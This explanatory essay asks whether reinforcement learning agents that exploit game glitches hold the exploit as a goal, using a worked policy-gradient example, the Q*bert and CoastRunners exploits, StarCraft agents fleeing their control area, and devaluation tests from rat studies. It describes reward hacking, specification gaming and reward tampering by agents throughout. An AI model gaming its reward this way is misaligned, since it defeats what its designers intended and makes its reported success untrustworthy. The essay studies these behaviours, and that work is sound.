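# When a reinforcement learning agent exploits a glitch, is the exploit its goal?

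## How an agent comes to exploit a glitch

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a robot simulator, and the training setup scores what happens with a number, the reward. Training then makes the actions that came before a high reward more likely. Developers used this method to train AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and now also use it to teach language models mathematics and programming.

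Environments can contain mistakes, such as a bug in a game that awards points by accident. An agent that runs into such a bug during training will often learn to trigger it repeatedly. One could reasonably say that the agent wants the points, that it wants the bug, or that it wants nothing and has learned a reflex. These descriptions lead to different predictions about what the agent will do when something changes. Choosing among them requires knowing how training changes an agent when a bug produces reward.

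### The policy and the learner

The word "agent" can refer to either the policy or the learner, and mixing up the two causes much confusion. The policy is the trained function that maps the agent's observations to its actions. In current systems, it is a neural network whose weights (adjustable numbers) determine how likely each action is in each situation. The learner is the training algorithm that changes those weights in response to reward. The learner runs only during training, but the policy can keep acting afterward with fixed weights. It is then called a frozen policy, and researchers can test it without changing it.

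The reward signal is the number that the training setup computes and the learner uses. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, in which later rewards can count for less than early ones. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard definition, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy $\pi$, $J(\pi)$, is its average return. A learner looks for policies of higher value. Nothing in the setup lists in advance which actions lead to high reward, so the agent has to try different actions, usually by choosing them with some randomness. This process, called exploration, is how the agent finds bugs.

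### A game with a bug in it

Suppose an agent is trained on a small platform game with four moves: left, right, jump and wait. Reaching the exit earns 10 points. In one room, a programming mistake gives 100 points for the sequence left, left, jump, right. Either event ends the run. A counter in the corner of the screen shows the score, and the training code passes the points to the agent as reward.

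The simplest policy for this room is a table. For each of the four steps, it holds four numbers, called logits, one per move. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: $p_a = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$. All sixteen logits start at zero, so every move has probability 0.25, and random play produces the sequence once in $4^4 = 256$ tries on average. Over 1,000 tries, there is only about a 2 percent chance of never triggering the bug.

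For the learner, take the plainest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After each run it nudges every logit in the direction that makes the moves just played more likely, by an amount proportional to the return:

$$z_{t,a} \leftarrow z_{t,a} + \alpha \, G \, \frac{\partial \log \pi_t(a_t)}{\partial z_{t,a}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the move played at step $t$, $\pi_t(a_t)$ is the probability the policy gave it, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, set to 0.01. For a softmax the derivative is $1 - p$ for the move played and $-p$ for each of the others. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and no baseline. (Many practical versions first subtract an expected return, the baseline, so that only better-than-expected runs get a push upwards.)

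Now suppose a run hits the bug. The return is 100, so $\alpha G = 1$. At each of the four steps the logit of the move played rises by 0.75 and the other three fall by 0.25. The new probability of that move is

$$\frac{e^{0.75}}{e^{0.75} + 3e^{-0.25}} \approx 0.475$$

and the probability of the whole sequence is $0.475^4 \approx 0.051$, up from 0.004. A single lucky run has made the exploit thirteen times as likely. A run that reaches the exit has a return of 10, and the same calculation lifts each move it played in the room from 0.25 to only 0.269.

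From there the process feeds on itself. A run that earns nothing leaves the logits alone, because its return of zero multiplies the whole update. If every run that misses the bug earns nothing, the first few hits look like this:

| Times the bug has paid | Probability of each of the four moves | Probability of the whole sequence | Average tries until the next hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.004 | 256 |
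| 1 | 0.475 | 0.051 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.646 | 0.174 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.745 | 0.308 | 3 |

The learner reinforced all four moves equally. Even if the first "left" had nothing to do with the bug, the first update would have raised its probability to 0.475. The updates to an irrelevant move tend to cancel out only over many runs. So a policy can become quite good at getting the reward before anything in it reflects which moves cause it.

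The reward of 100 multiplied a gradient inside the learner's formula. The policy's only input, before and after the update, was the step number, so it never observed the reward. The reward's only lasting effect was to change the policy's logits. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* bases a general argument about goals on the fact that reward acts by changing the agent's network.

The policy of an ordinary game-playing agent doesn't receive the reward as an input unless designers add it, though the wording of papers can obscure this. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), a study of agents for Atari games, lists the reward signal among the "inputs to the agent", along with the pixels on the screen. But the network it describes receives only a stack of four greyscale frames, 84 by 84 pixels each. The reward goes to the training algorithm. If the screen shows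 a score counter, the network receives it as part of the picture, and a policy could come to respond to it, but those pixels are not the number the training algorithm uses.

The sixteen-logit table is too simple to raise a serious question about goals. It ignores the room, and would play left, left, jump, right even if a brick wall blocked the way. If a neural network that takes the screen as input were trained with the same kind of update, it would no longer be obvious whether the exploit was its goal. The update rule alone does not determine whether the network contains a slightly better version of the table or something that represents the bug, or the counter, and steers towards it.

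### Reward hacking and reward tampering

Researchers call what happens in this game reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a case where a designer's written objective has an easy solution that formally maximises it but perverts what the designer meant. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the broader term "specification gaming" for any behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of a task without achieving the intended outcome, including the exploitation of simulator bugs. They place the fault in the specification, and point out that anyone judging only the learning algorithm should welcome such behaviour, because the algorithm has found a new way to do what was specified.

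Skalse and colleagues formalize this idea. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with $J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi')$ and $J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$. In the invented game, let $J_1$ be the score and $J_2$ what the designers cared about. A policy that always takes the exit earns 10 on both. A policy that always triggers the bug earns 100 on the first and 0 on the second, so the pair is hackable. The condition depends only on what policies earn, not on what goes on inside them, so showing that an agent is reward hacking doesn't establish whether it has a goal.

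Reward tampering is narrower than reward hacking. It means changing the reward signal or the code that computes it. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a board-game agent that interferes with the sensor that counts the score, and note that this failure is usually called wireheading. In the invented game, the unaltered scoring code awards the 100 points, so the exploit is reward hacking without tampering. If the same four moves overwrote the reward stored in the training setup's memory, the exploit would be tampering.

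The line between exploiting a glitch and tampering with the reward signal is thin. Amodei and colleagues mention that a player of *Super Mario World* can in principle run arbitrary code from inside the game, so a glitch in a game can in principle give an agent access to the program that scores it. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of hacking and call the line between it and other kinds of hacking somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could penalise tampering wherever the state of the environment records its effects. The distinction still matters for a question about goals, because only an agent that pursues the reward signal itself would have a reason to tamper with that signal in a way that left the score on the screen unchanged.

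### Q\*bert

In the arcade game Q\*bert, the player jumps around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's colour by landing on it, and has to avoid enemies until every cube has changed (BBC, *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*). Chrabaszcz and colleagues at the University of Freiburg trained agents on the Atari version and found two exploits.

In one of them, the agent stands next to an enemy and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, the agent collects the points for the kill, and the cycle starts again. The preprint explains this as a trade in which the agent gives up a life and earns enough points to gain a new one. The published version instead attributes it to a known bug that stops the game from counting the jump as a lost life. The behaviour is the same in both accounts, so watching the agent does not reveal whether it exploits a rule or a fault,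 which depends on the game's code.

The other exploit was new. The agent completes the first level and then hops from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game does not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms start to blink and the agent gains close to a million points within the time limit. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that the behaviour did not look right and that he would not expect it in the arcade version. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, someone has since reproduced the bug on an original Atari console, which suggests that it is in the game and not in the emulator.

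The exploit appeared unevenly across training runs and test games. The authors ran training three times and tested each final policy on 30 games. One policy averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Policies saved earlier in training scored no more than 8,000 in any of the three runs. Even the record-setting policy triggered the bug in only 8 of its 30 test games, and the other 22 ended with low scores. Eight games at a little under a million points would be enough to produce its average.

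Those 30 games used the same weights, and the network always played the action it rated highest, so the difference between a million points and a poor score came from the starting conditions. Each game opened with a random number of steps, up to 30, in which the agent did nothing. If the agent missed the exploit because the opening ran a few frames longer, that could mean it had learned a brittle routine, or that it aimed at the glitch and was bad at reaching it. The same fragility appeared in games without any bug. The best Breakout policy, for example, quickly lost from some starting positions. The agent's success in eight of the 30 games therefore shows how reliably it reached the glitch, but not whether the glitch was its goal.

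The training method was an evolution strategy, rather than the policy gradient used in the invented game. In each round the algorithm made 798 copies of the current network, added random noise to the roughly 1.7 million weights of each copy, and had each copy play one game. It then ranked the copies by score and formed the next network as a weighted average of the best 50. The top copy's share of the average was about 8 percent, and the fiftieth's was about 0.02 percent. These shares depended only on rank, so a top copy that scored a million points had no more influence than if it had beaten the runner-up by one point.

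So the algorithm selected whole policies and never credited individual moves. In remarks to The Register, reprinted in Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q\*bert*, the researchers guessed how the agent came to exploit the bug. The agent first had to learn, by many small improvements, to almost complete the first level. Then one noisy copy probably ran into the bug, scored highest and got the largest weight, which slowly moved the network into a region where more and more copies ran into the bug. The growth was self-reinforcing, as in the table above, but the mechanism was different. Here too, the score changed the weights from outside the network, and the trained network took only pictures as input.

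They added that they did not know exactly what triggers the bug, and that triggering it might require play that looks wasteful at first. If so, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would have had a hard time finding it, because it picks up strategies that soon bring small rewards.

### Exploits without a bug, and bugs outside the score

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI included in an internal benchmark, the agent exploited the scoring rules rather than a bug. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the game awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. OpenAI's staff had assumed that the score would still reflect how well the boat raced. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire,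 crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The game worked as its makers intended, and the mistake was using its score as the reward for racing, so this is strictly reward hacking without a glitch. A fixed list of button presses could hardly keep reaching the targets on time after a collision, so the policy must have responded to what was on the screen. It could still be a routine, because a routine can respond to a situation (turn when the target appears) without adjusting to the results of that response.

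In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes published in August, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) remark that the boat would probably never have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had had no lagoon. They sort such cases into two groups: loopholes in the reward, and weaknesses in the environment that let an agent reach the stated objective in a way nobody intended. One environment case comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which separate agents control the units of an army in small battles. In early experiments the reward went up, and the researchers believed that training was going to plan. When they looked at the play, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where the training software controlled the units. Outside that area, StarCraft II's built-in computer player took over and fought well enough to collect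 the reward. The researchers then fixed the boundary.

Dharna and colleagues write that they would have classified this case as a reward loophole if they had introduced a penalty for the handover instead. Their two groups therefore depend partly on how people fixed the problem. This is a reasonable way to organise repairs, but it gives no information about the agent. The rising reward also gave little, because it was equally consistent with agents that had learned to fight and agents that had learned to leave.

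Another of their anecdotes shows why it helps to distinguish the learner from the policy. OpenAI researchers trained agents to craft tools in the game Minecraft and rewarded them for obtaining items. Clicking an item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment makes the item appear without crafting. This phantom item is useless, but the agents were rewarded for it. Agents that started from a network trained broadly on videos of human play learned to collect phantom items, so they never had the real crafting table they needed to make a pickaxe. Agents that started from a network trained on the first minutes of human play did not have this problem. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that has already learned to make better tools would abandon the shortcut if it encountered it again, because phantom items block larger rewards later.

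Even if they are right, the learning algorithm is enough to explain the change, and we need not conclude that the agent cared about total reward all along and saw through the trick. Runs with phantom items end with lower returns, so the updates make phantom items rarer, just as updates made left, left, jump, right more common. When a policy drops an exploit during training, the updates have changed the policy, and that change would look the same whether or not the policy ever had a goal.

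### Four descriptions of the trained agent

After training in the invented game, an agent with a neural network as its policy plays left, left, jump, right almost every time it is in the room with the bug. Four descriptions fit this behavior.

- The agent has a routine. The sight of the room sets off the four moves, and the agent does not adjust them to what they bring about. Psychologists call this a habit.
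- The agent has the goal of causing the glitch. Its behaviour is organised to make that event happen, and it would use other moves if the event required them.
- The agent has the goal of points. It acts to make the score go up, and the glitch is the best means it has found.
- The agent has the goal of the reward signal. It acts to raise the number that the learner uses, and the score matters to it only because the training code turns points into reward.

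Published accounts tend to pick one of these without argument. OpenAI writes that a reward function like the one in CoastRunners leads an agent to put "the acquisition of reward signals" above other measures of success, which describes an agent whose goal is reward. Amodei and colleagues similarly write that, from the agent's point of view, a bug in the reward function is a valid strategy like any other for achieving reward. Dharna and colleagues, discussing the CoastRunners boat, describe algorithms as "simply trying to maximize their score", which makes points the goal. The Freiburg preprint describes a Q\*bert agent that "stops showing interest in completing the level", which implies that it was interested before.

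These descriptions may be only convenient ways of talking. None of them rests on a test that could have favoured another description, and training records could not have supplied one. In the invented game, the room, the glitch, the rising counter and the reward appeared together every time the exploit worked, so all four descriptions predict the same four moves. Their predictions differ only when someone freezes the policy and changes one of those things while leaving the rest alone.

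## Telling a goal from a routine

Psychologists faced this problem with rats. A hungry rat that gets food for pressing a lever soon presses it often, and two theories from the first half of the twentieth century explain this equally well. Edward Thorndike proposed that the food strengthens a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so the rat presses because it sees the lever. According to Edward Tolman, the rat learns that pressing produces food and presses because it wants the food. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour a habit, or routine, and the second goal-directed action.

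The theories predict different behavior when the rat's circumstances change. Drummond and Niv (2020) explain that, under Tolman's theory, the rat should respond to changes in the value of the outcome and in the contingency (the dependence of the outcome on the action). It should press less once it no longer wants the food, and stop once pressing no longer produces food. Under Thorndike's theory, the rat should keep pressing in both cases until new experience weakens the link.

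Each prediction has its own test. Outcome devaluation makes the food unattractive without changing the lever. Contingency degradation delivers the food, still attractive, whether or not the animal presses the lever. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical experiment of this kind, in which the animal then presses less.

### Devaluation in rats

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food for free. They then taught the rats to dislike one of the foods by pairing it with illness. For the experimental group this was the food earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the free food. Both groups had therefore pressed the lever, eaten both foods and fallen ill. When the rats got the lever back, the experimental group pressed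 less than the control group. The result held whether the two foods had come on separate days or in strict alternation within a session, and a later check found the two aversions about equally strong.

No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food that disgusted it. To press less, a rat had to combine two facts it had learned on separate occasions: pressing brings this food, and this food is now bad.

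The lever delivered nothing during the test, which psychologists call an extinction test. If it had delivered the spoiled food, the nasty taste could have weakened a habit directly, so pressing would have declined under either theory. Without food, both groups gradually stop pressing, but any difference between them must come from what they knew when the test began.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) shows that a test can mislead when it delivers the reward. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and half did the reverse. After one session in which the sequence earned sugar water, eight rats were immediately injected with lithium chloride, which makes a rat ill. The other eight were injected six hours later, too late to put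 them off the sugar. The next day, in an extinction test, which delivered no sugar, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. When a later session delivered sugar again, they soon cut back on both. That session alone would suggest that both actions had depended on the sugar's value from the start.

The exploit in the invented game is also a sequence, and the rat experiments give a reason not to treat a sequence as a unit. Balleine and colleagues attributed the drop in the second action to a Pavlovian process, in which closeness to food prompts behaviour without any knowledge of what the action achieves, rather than to a goal. The first action did fall in a second experiment, once the rats had tasted the sugar again after their illness. So the action that had looked like a habit did depend on the sugar's value, but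 only after the rats had learned how it now tasted.

Repetition may turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, describe the standard evidence, a 1982 study by Adams. Some of his rats made 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation and others made 500. In the extinction test, only the rats that had made 100 presses pressed less after the devaluation. Those that had made 500 pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued.

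A reinforcement learning agent may repeat an exploit millions of times, but the evidence on repetition is too uneven to conclude that the agent must end up with a habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) reports that rats were sensitive to devaluation after 16 training sessions, but not after two or eight sessions or after extended training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits in people experimentally.

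Having a choice during training also seems to matter. Klossek and colleagues had 42 young children touch pictures on a screen to play clips from two cartoons, then bored them with one of the cartoons. The 21 children who had been free to choose between the pictures during training now favoured the picture for the other cartoon. The 21 who had trained on one picture at a time showed no such preference, although they had seen about as many clips. Late in training on the invented game, the agent uses the exploit in nearly every run, so it gets little practice at choosing between the bug and the exit. Studies of rats and children can't establish whether that pushes a neural network towards a routine.

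The answer may also be a matter of degree. The lecture slides *minor action puzzle* quote Dickinson recalling that some lever pressing continued after the food was devalued, and that he and Adams suspected it was habitual. The same rat seems to have pressed the lever partly for the food and partly out of habit.

### News that arrives by another route

In all these experiments, the animal learns something away from the lever, and the experimenters test whether its pressing changes as a result. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat this kind of change as a general mark of goals, which they define as representations that combine with others, including new knowledge about the world, to guide behaviour. For example, a runner who is training for a marathon and wants to avoid injury learns that stretching helps, and adds it to the routine. The goal and the new fact are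 enough to produce this change, even though the runner has never been rewarded for stretching. Abel and Ho write that habits "may not be rational", and a habit of running the same loop every morning contains nothing that could combine with a fact about stretching.

They call this capacity perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour, but they don't offer it as a definition. In their example of devaluation, an experimenter moves the water in a maze, and a rat with little training stops going to the old place. This looks more like a change of contingency, since the water is as good as it ever was. The two tests are easy to confuse because whether a change is a devaluation or a change of contingency depends on what the agent wants. If the bug in the invented game stops giving points, an agent that wants the glitch has lost nothing, but for an agent that wants points, the change removes the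 link between the four moves and the outcome.

### Four changes to the invented game

Suppose the agent's weights are frozen, and suppose for the moment that it somehow knows about each change before it acts. The experimenter makes one change at a time:

- The glitch still happens, but it pays no points and therefore no reward. The exit still pays 10.
- The old sequence does nothing, and right, right, jump, left now triggers the glitch for 100 points.
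- The exit pays 200 points. The glitch still pays 100.
- The glitch still adds 100 points to the counter, but the training code ignores the counter and pays a reward of 100 for waiting four times.

| What the agent has | Glitch pays no points | New sequence triggers the glitch | Exit pays 200 | Reward comes from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A routine | Old sequence | Old sequence | Old sequence | Old sequence |
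| The goal of causing the glitch | Old sequence | New sequence | Old sequence | Old sequence |
| The goal of points | Exit | New sequence | Exit | Old sequence |
| The goal of the reward signal | Exit | New sequence | Exit | Waits |

An agent following a routine makes the same moves throughout, because it responds only to how the room looks, and that doesn't change. An agent whose goal is to cause the glitch changes its moves only when the glitch requires different ones. In the other cases it gives up points, triggering a worthless glitch when the exit is worth 10 and passing up an exit worth 200. An agent whose goal is points takes the exit in both those cases. Only an agent whose goal is the reward signal would wait four times for a reward that never reaches the counter, since waiting earns no points.

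So only changing the sequence distinguishes a routine from every kind of goal, while the other three changes help identify the goal. An agent could also care about more than one of these outcomes, which the experimenter could test by raising the value of the exit in small steps. An agent that cares only about points should switch as soon as the exit gives more than 100. If it doesn't switch until the exit gives 150, the glitch is worth an extra 50 points to it.

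### Why a frozen policy looks like a routine

The table holds only if the agent knows about the change, and a frozen policy with no memory cannot know. The room looks the same after each of the four changes, so the agent would play left, left, jump, right even if its network represented the score and steered towards it. Every such policy therefore produces the top row of the table, so the result can't show whether the policy has a goal. The Q\*bert agents were in nearly the same position because their networks received only the last four frames.

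Freezing the weights prevents new learning during the test, as withholding the food did for the rats. But between training and test, the rats ate the food and became ill, which taught them that it was no longer worth eating. A frozen game-playing network has no comparable experience before its test.

Leaving the learner switched on creates the opposite problem. In the sixteen-logit table, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.308 after the bug has produced a reward three times. If the bug then stops producing rewards, the plain update rule leaves the sequence at 0.308 until some run happens to reach the exit, because a return of zero changes no logits. With a fixed baseline of 100, representing the usual reward as the expected one, a return of zero counts as −100. After one unrewarded run of the sequence, the probability of each move falls from 0.745 to 0.676, and that of the whole sequence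 falls to 0.208. After another, the sequence is at 0.109. The table abandons the devalued exploit within a few runs, though it contains nothing that could represent a point, a glitch or a room. A policy still in training adapts in this way whatever it had learned before, so its adaptation is no evidence of a goal.

The tests can tell only if the agent can take in a fact while its weights stay fixed, and can use that fact in choosing its moves. Research on the brain describes the difference in terms borrowed from reinforcement learning. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, propose that two systems compete to control an animal's choices, and that they trade computational simplicity against flexible use of experience. Model-free control, the simple kind, stores a value for each action and adjusts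 it after each try:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta \left[ r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward that follows, $s'$ the next situation and $\eta$ the step size. Model-based control keeps a model of what leads to what, and works out the values when it needs them:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \left[ R(s') + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \right]$$

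$P$ is the agent's estimate of what each action leads to, and $R$ is how much it values the result. In the invented game, both methods give each of the four moves a value of 100 by the end of training. Now the agent learns that the glitch gives no reward. In the model-based calculation, $R$ for the glitch drops to 0, the value of the first "left" drops with it, and the exit, worth 10, becomes the better choice before the agent moves again. The model-free values don't change until the agent tries the sequence again, and then the change spreads backwards from the last move. With $\eta = 0.5$, the final "right" falls to 50 after one unrewarded run, while the other three moves stay at 100. The first "left" doesn't fall until the fourth such run, and then only to about 94.

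Kool and colleagues (2018) describe the same contrast. Model-based control can change behavior without relearning, but it takes more time and computation than looking up a stored value. Some evidence suggests that the devaluation test and the model-based equation identify the same thing in people. In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, volunteers turned away from a devalued outcome in one task, and the same group showed signs of model-based choice in another, though the analyses covered only 14 and 17 people.

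When researchers call an artificial agent "model-free", they usually mean the algorithm that trains it. REINFORCE is model-free in this sense because it never builds a model of the game. The neural network it trains could still develop one if predicting consequences helped it earn reward, so knowing the training algorithm is not enough to predict how the network would behave in a devaluation test.

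A frozen policy can also take in new information through memory. A network that carries information from one attempt to the next can detect that the counter stayed still and then try something else. But training may have produced a rule such as "if the counter doesn't move, change moves", which is a routine with one more trigger. The rat experimenters had the same problem, because here too the agent encounters the worthless outcome during the test. It would be better to give the agent this information separately, perhaps by showing it a recording in which the glitch yields no reward, and then look at its first attempt.

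Experimenters can change an outcome's value for people by telling them about the change. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning* describes a task in which participants tilt a vending machine left or right to get different outcomes. Each participant must first answer six questions in a row correctly about which tilt leads to which outcome. The experimenters then tell them that one outcome is now worth fewer credits, and watch which way they tilt the machine with no feedback. Without the questions, a failure to switch could simply mean that the person never knew the connection. A language model can also be told about such a change in writing, so it is a better subject for these tests than a network that receives only pictures, though it would need the same check on what it knows.

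### Useless steps

Where no such test is possible, the exploit itself may contain clues. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons five seconds of access to food at regular intervals (15 seconds, according to Staddon and Simmelhag's 1971 paper *The "Superstition" Experiment*), regardless of what they did. Six of the eight birds developed a clear ritual. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner called the behaviour superstitious and held that the food had reinforced whatever the bird happened to be doing when the food arrived.

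That explanation is in dispute for pigeons. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) concluded that the rituals probably develop from movements pigeons naturally make around feeding, and that frequent food and the surroundings bring these movements out. The explanation is known to hold for a policy-gradient learner, because rewarded runs reinforce useless moves along with useful ones. Suppose the glitch in the invented game needs only left, jump, right. If chance has given the agent a strong preference for the extra "left", training does not tend to remove it, because the updates to that move cancel out on average.

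A useless step is weak evidence of a routine. An agent that aimed at the glitch and knew what caused it could leave the step out, but the agent might aim at the glitch and be wrong about the cause. If the step doesn't reduce its reward, it has little reason to find out. The absence of useless steps is no better as evidence of a goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 is worth 72.9 on the fourth move and 81 on the third, so training would favour the shorter sequence in any policy, including the sixteen-logit table. A more informative test would be to tell a capable agent that the step does nothing, penalise the step, and see whether the agent still takes it.

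### Randomly repeated actions

Some agents get high scores by memorising a list of moves. This is possible in Atari games because they are almost entirely deterministic, so the same moves from the same start give the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) demonstrates this with an algorithm called the Brute. It records every sequence of moves and screens it has encountered, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

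To catch such agents, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At every step there is a 25 percent chance that the game ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action. They compared the Brute with DQN, a standard method that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen. These are the average scores:

| Game | Brute, no repeats | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no repeats | DQN, sticky actions |
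|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost more than 95 percent of its score on Asterix and about 90 percent on Space Invaders, while DQN lost little or nothing. A modest loss would not have shown much. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduces a software framework for this kind of research, reports that sticky actions typically lower the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, though both still learn.

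These scores come from agents that were still learning, with random repeats present throughout, so they show that the Brute cannot learn well in a noisy game. They don't show whether a frozen policy would fail when noise is first introduced. The Brute is also a strange example of an agent without a goal, because it computes the value of each recorded history backwards from the rewards, much as the model-based equation does. It fails because a random repeat soon takes the game into a history it has no record of, and it can't generalize from similar ones.

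Sticky actions show whether an agent depends on a fixed list of moves. In the invented game, a repeat of the first "left" does no harm, since the next move is "left" anyway. The jump and the final "right" each take effect with probability 0.75, so a memorised list triggers the bug in $0.75^2$, or about 56 percent, of runs. Suppose the room allows further moves, and the game replaces the jump with a third "left". The last two moves are still left, left, so an agent that keeps track of its moves can jump again, while an agent with a memorised list goes on to "right" and misses. But the agent that jumps again might have only a set of reactions, such as "jump after two lefts", which would also be a routine. DQN, which is model-free, did well on the test.

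Machado and colleagues mention that an agent can exploit a bug in Q\*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. The Freiburg researchers started each test game with a random number of idle steps, but Machado and colleagues point out that this leaves everything after the start deterministic, and that methods like the Brute still perform well. Sticky actions would be a stricter test, but they would also disrupt the timing that the bug requires. An agent trying to cause the glitch could then fail almost as often as one replaying a list of actions, and only its behavior after a failed attempt could help to tell them apart.

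## Formal definitions of a goal, and why any exploit can be given one

Take any policy $\pi$ that always makes the same move in the same situation. There is a reward function under which that policy is perfect:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the invented game, this function gives a reward of 1 for each of the moves left, left, jump and right. The trained agent gets a total of 4, the most any policy can get, so it does maximise a reward for performing the exploit. If that were enough to have a goal, the exploit would be the agent's goal and there would be nothing left to test. But the same construction works for the sixteen-logit table, for an agent that walks into a wall all day, and for a stone, which maximises a reward for lying still. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that every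 measure of goal-directedness needs some way to avoid this triviality problem.

The problem is an extreme case of a difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out a reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) first characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal. For the exploit in the invented game, it also includes a reward for the glitch, a reward for points, and a reward for points in which the exit is worth 99 instead of 10. More data of the same kind does not help, because according to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch), even perfect information about optimal behaviour fails to identify the reward function. The paper does offer a solution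 for problems in which the agent is also rewarded for keeping its choices random.

Even if a definition bans rewards for moves, any exploit can still be given a goal, because a character's position at each step shows which moves it made. A reward for standing one square to the left after the first move, two squares to the left after the second, and so on would fit the exploit just as closely. A useful definition must therefore require more than a reward function that fits the behavior.

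### The intentional stance

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when the intentional stance is useful for predicting what it will do. In this stance, we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what would satisfy them. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) sets out this strategy and another of Dennett's, the physical stance, in which we predict what a system will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

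Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same things. Orseau and colleagues place AlphaGo's policy network at the opposite end from the stone. The network only reacts to the board, without searching ahead, but it still plays Go well. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

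The trivial reward function does badly by this standard. We must already know the policy to write down which move the function rewards in each situation, so it predicts nothing that the policy doesn't. Attributing a goal to the sixteen-logit table doesn't help either, since "it plays left, left, jump, right" is as short as any description of a goal and predicts just as well. A goal would be a more useful description of a network that reached the bug from many starting points and past many obstacles, because "it is trying to cause the glitch" would then replace a long list of reactions.

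The AlphaGo example also shows that Dennett's standard is looser than the psychologists'. A large enough collection of reactions can warrant the intentional stance even if none of them would change if the outcome lost its value.

### Comparing two descriptions with Bayes' rule

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by the function it optimises. They then average over many possible devices and many possible agents, and compare how well the two averages predict what the system did. With equal starting odds,

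$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability that the goal-based descriptions together gave to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ is the probability that the mechanical ones gave to it.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about $10^{14}$ different rules. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by more than 900 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device, though it could also be described as trying to avoid walls. One that took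 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

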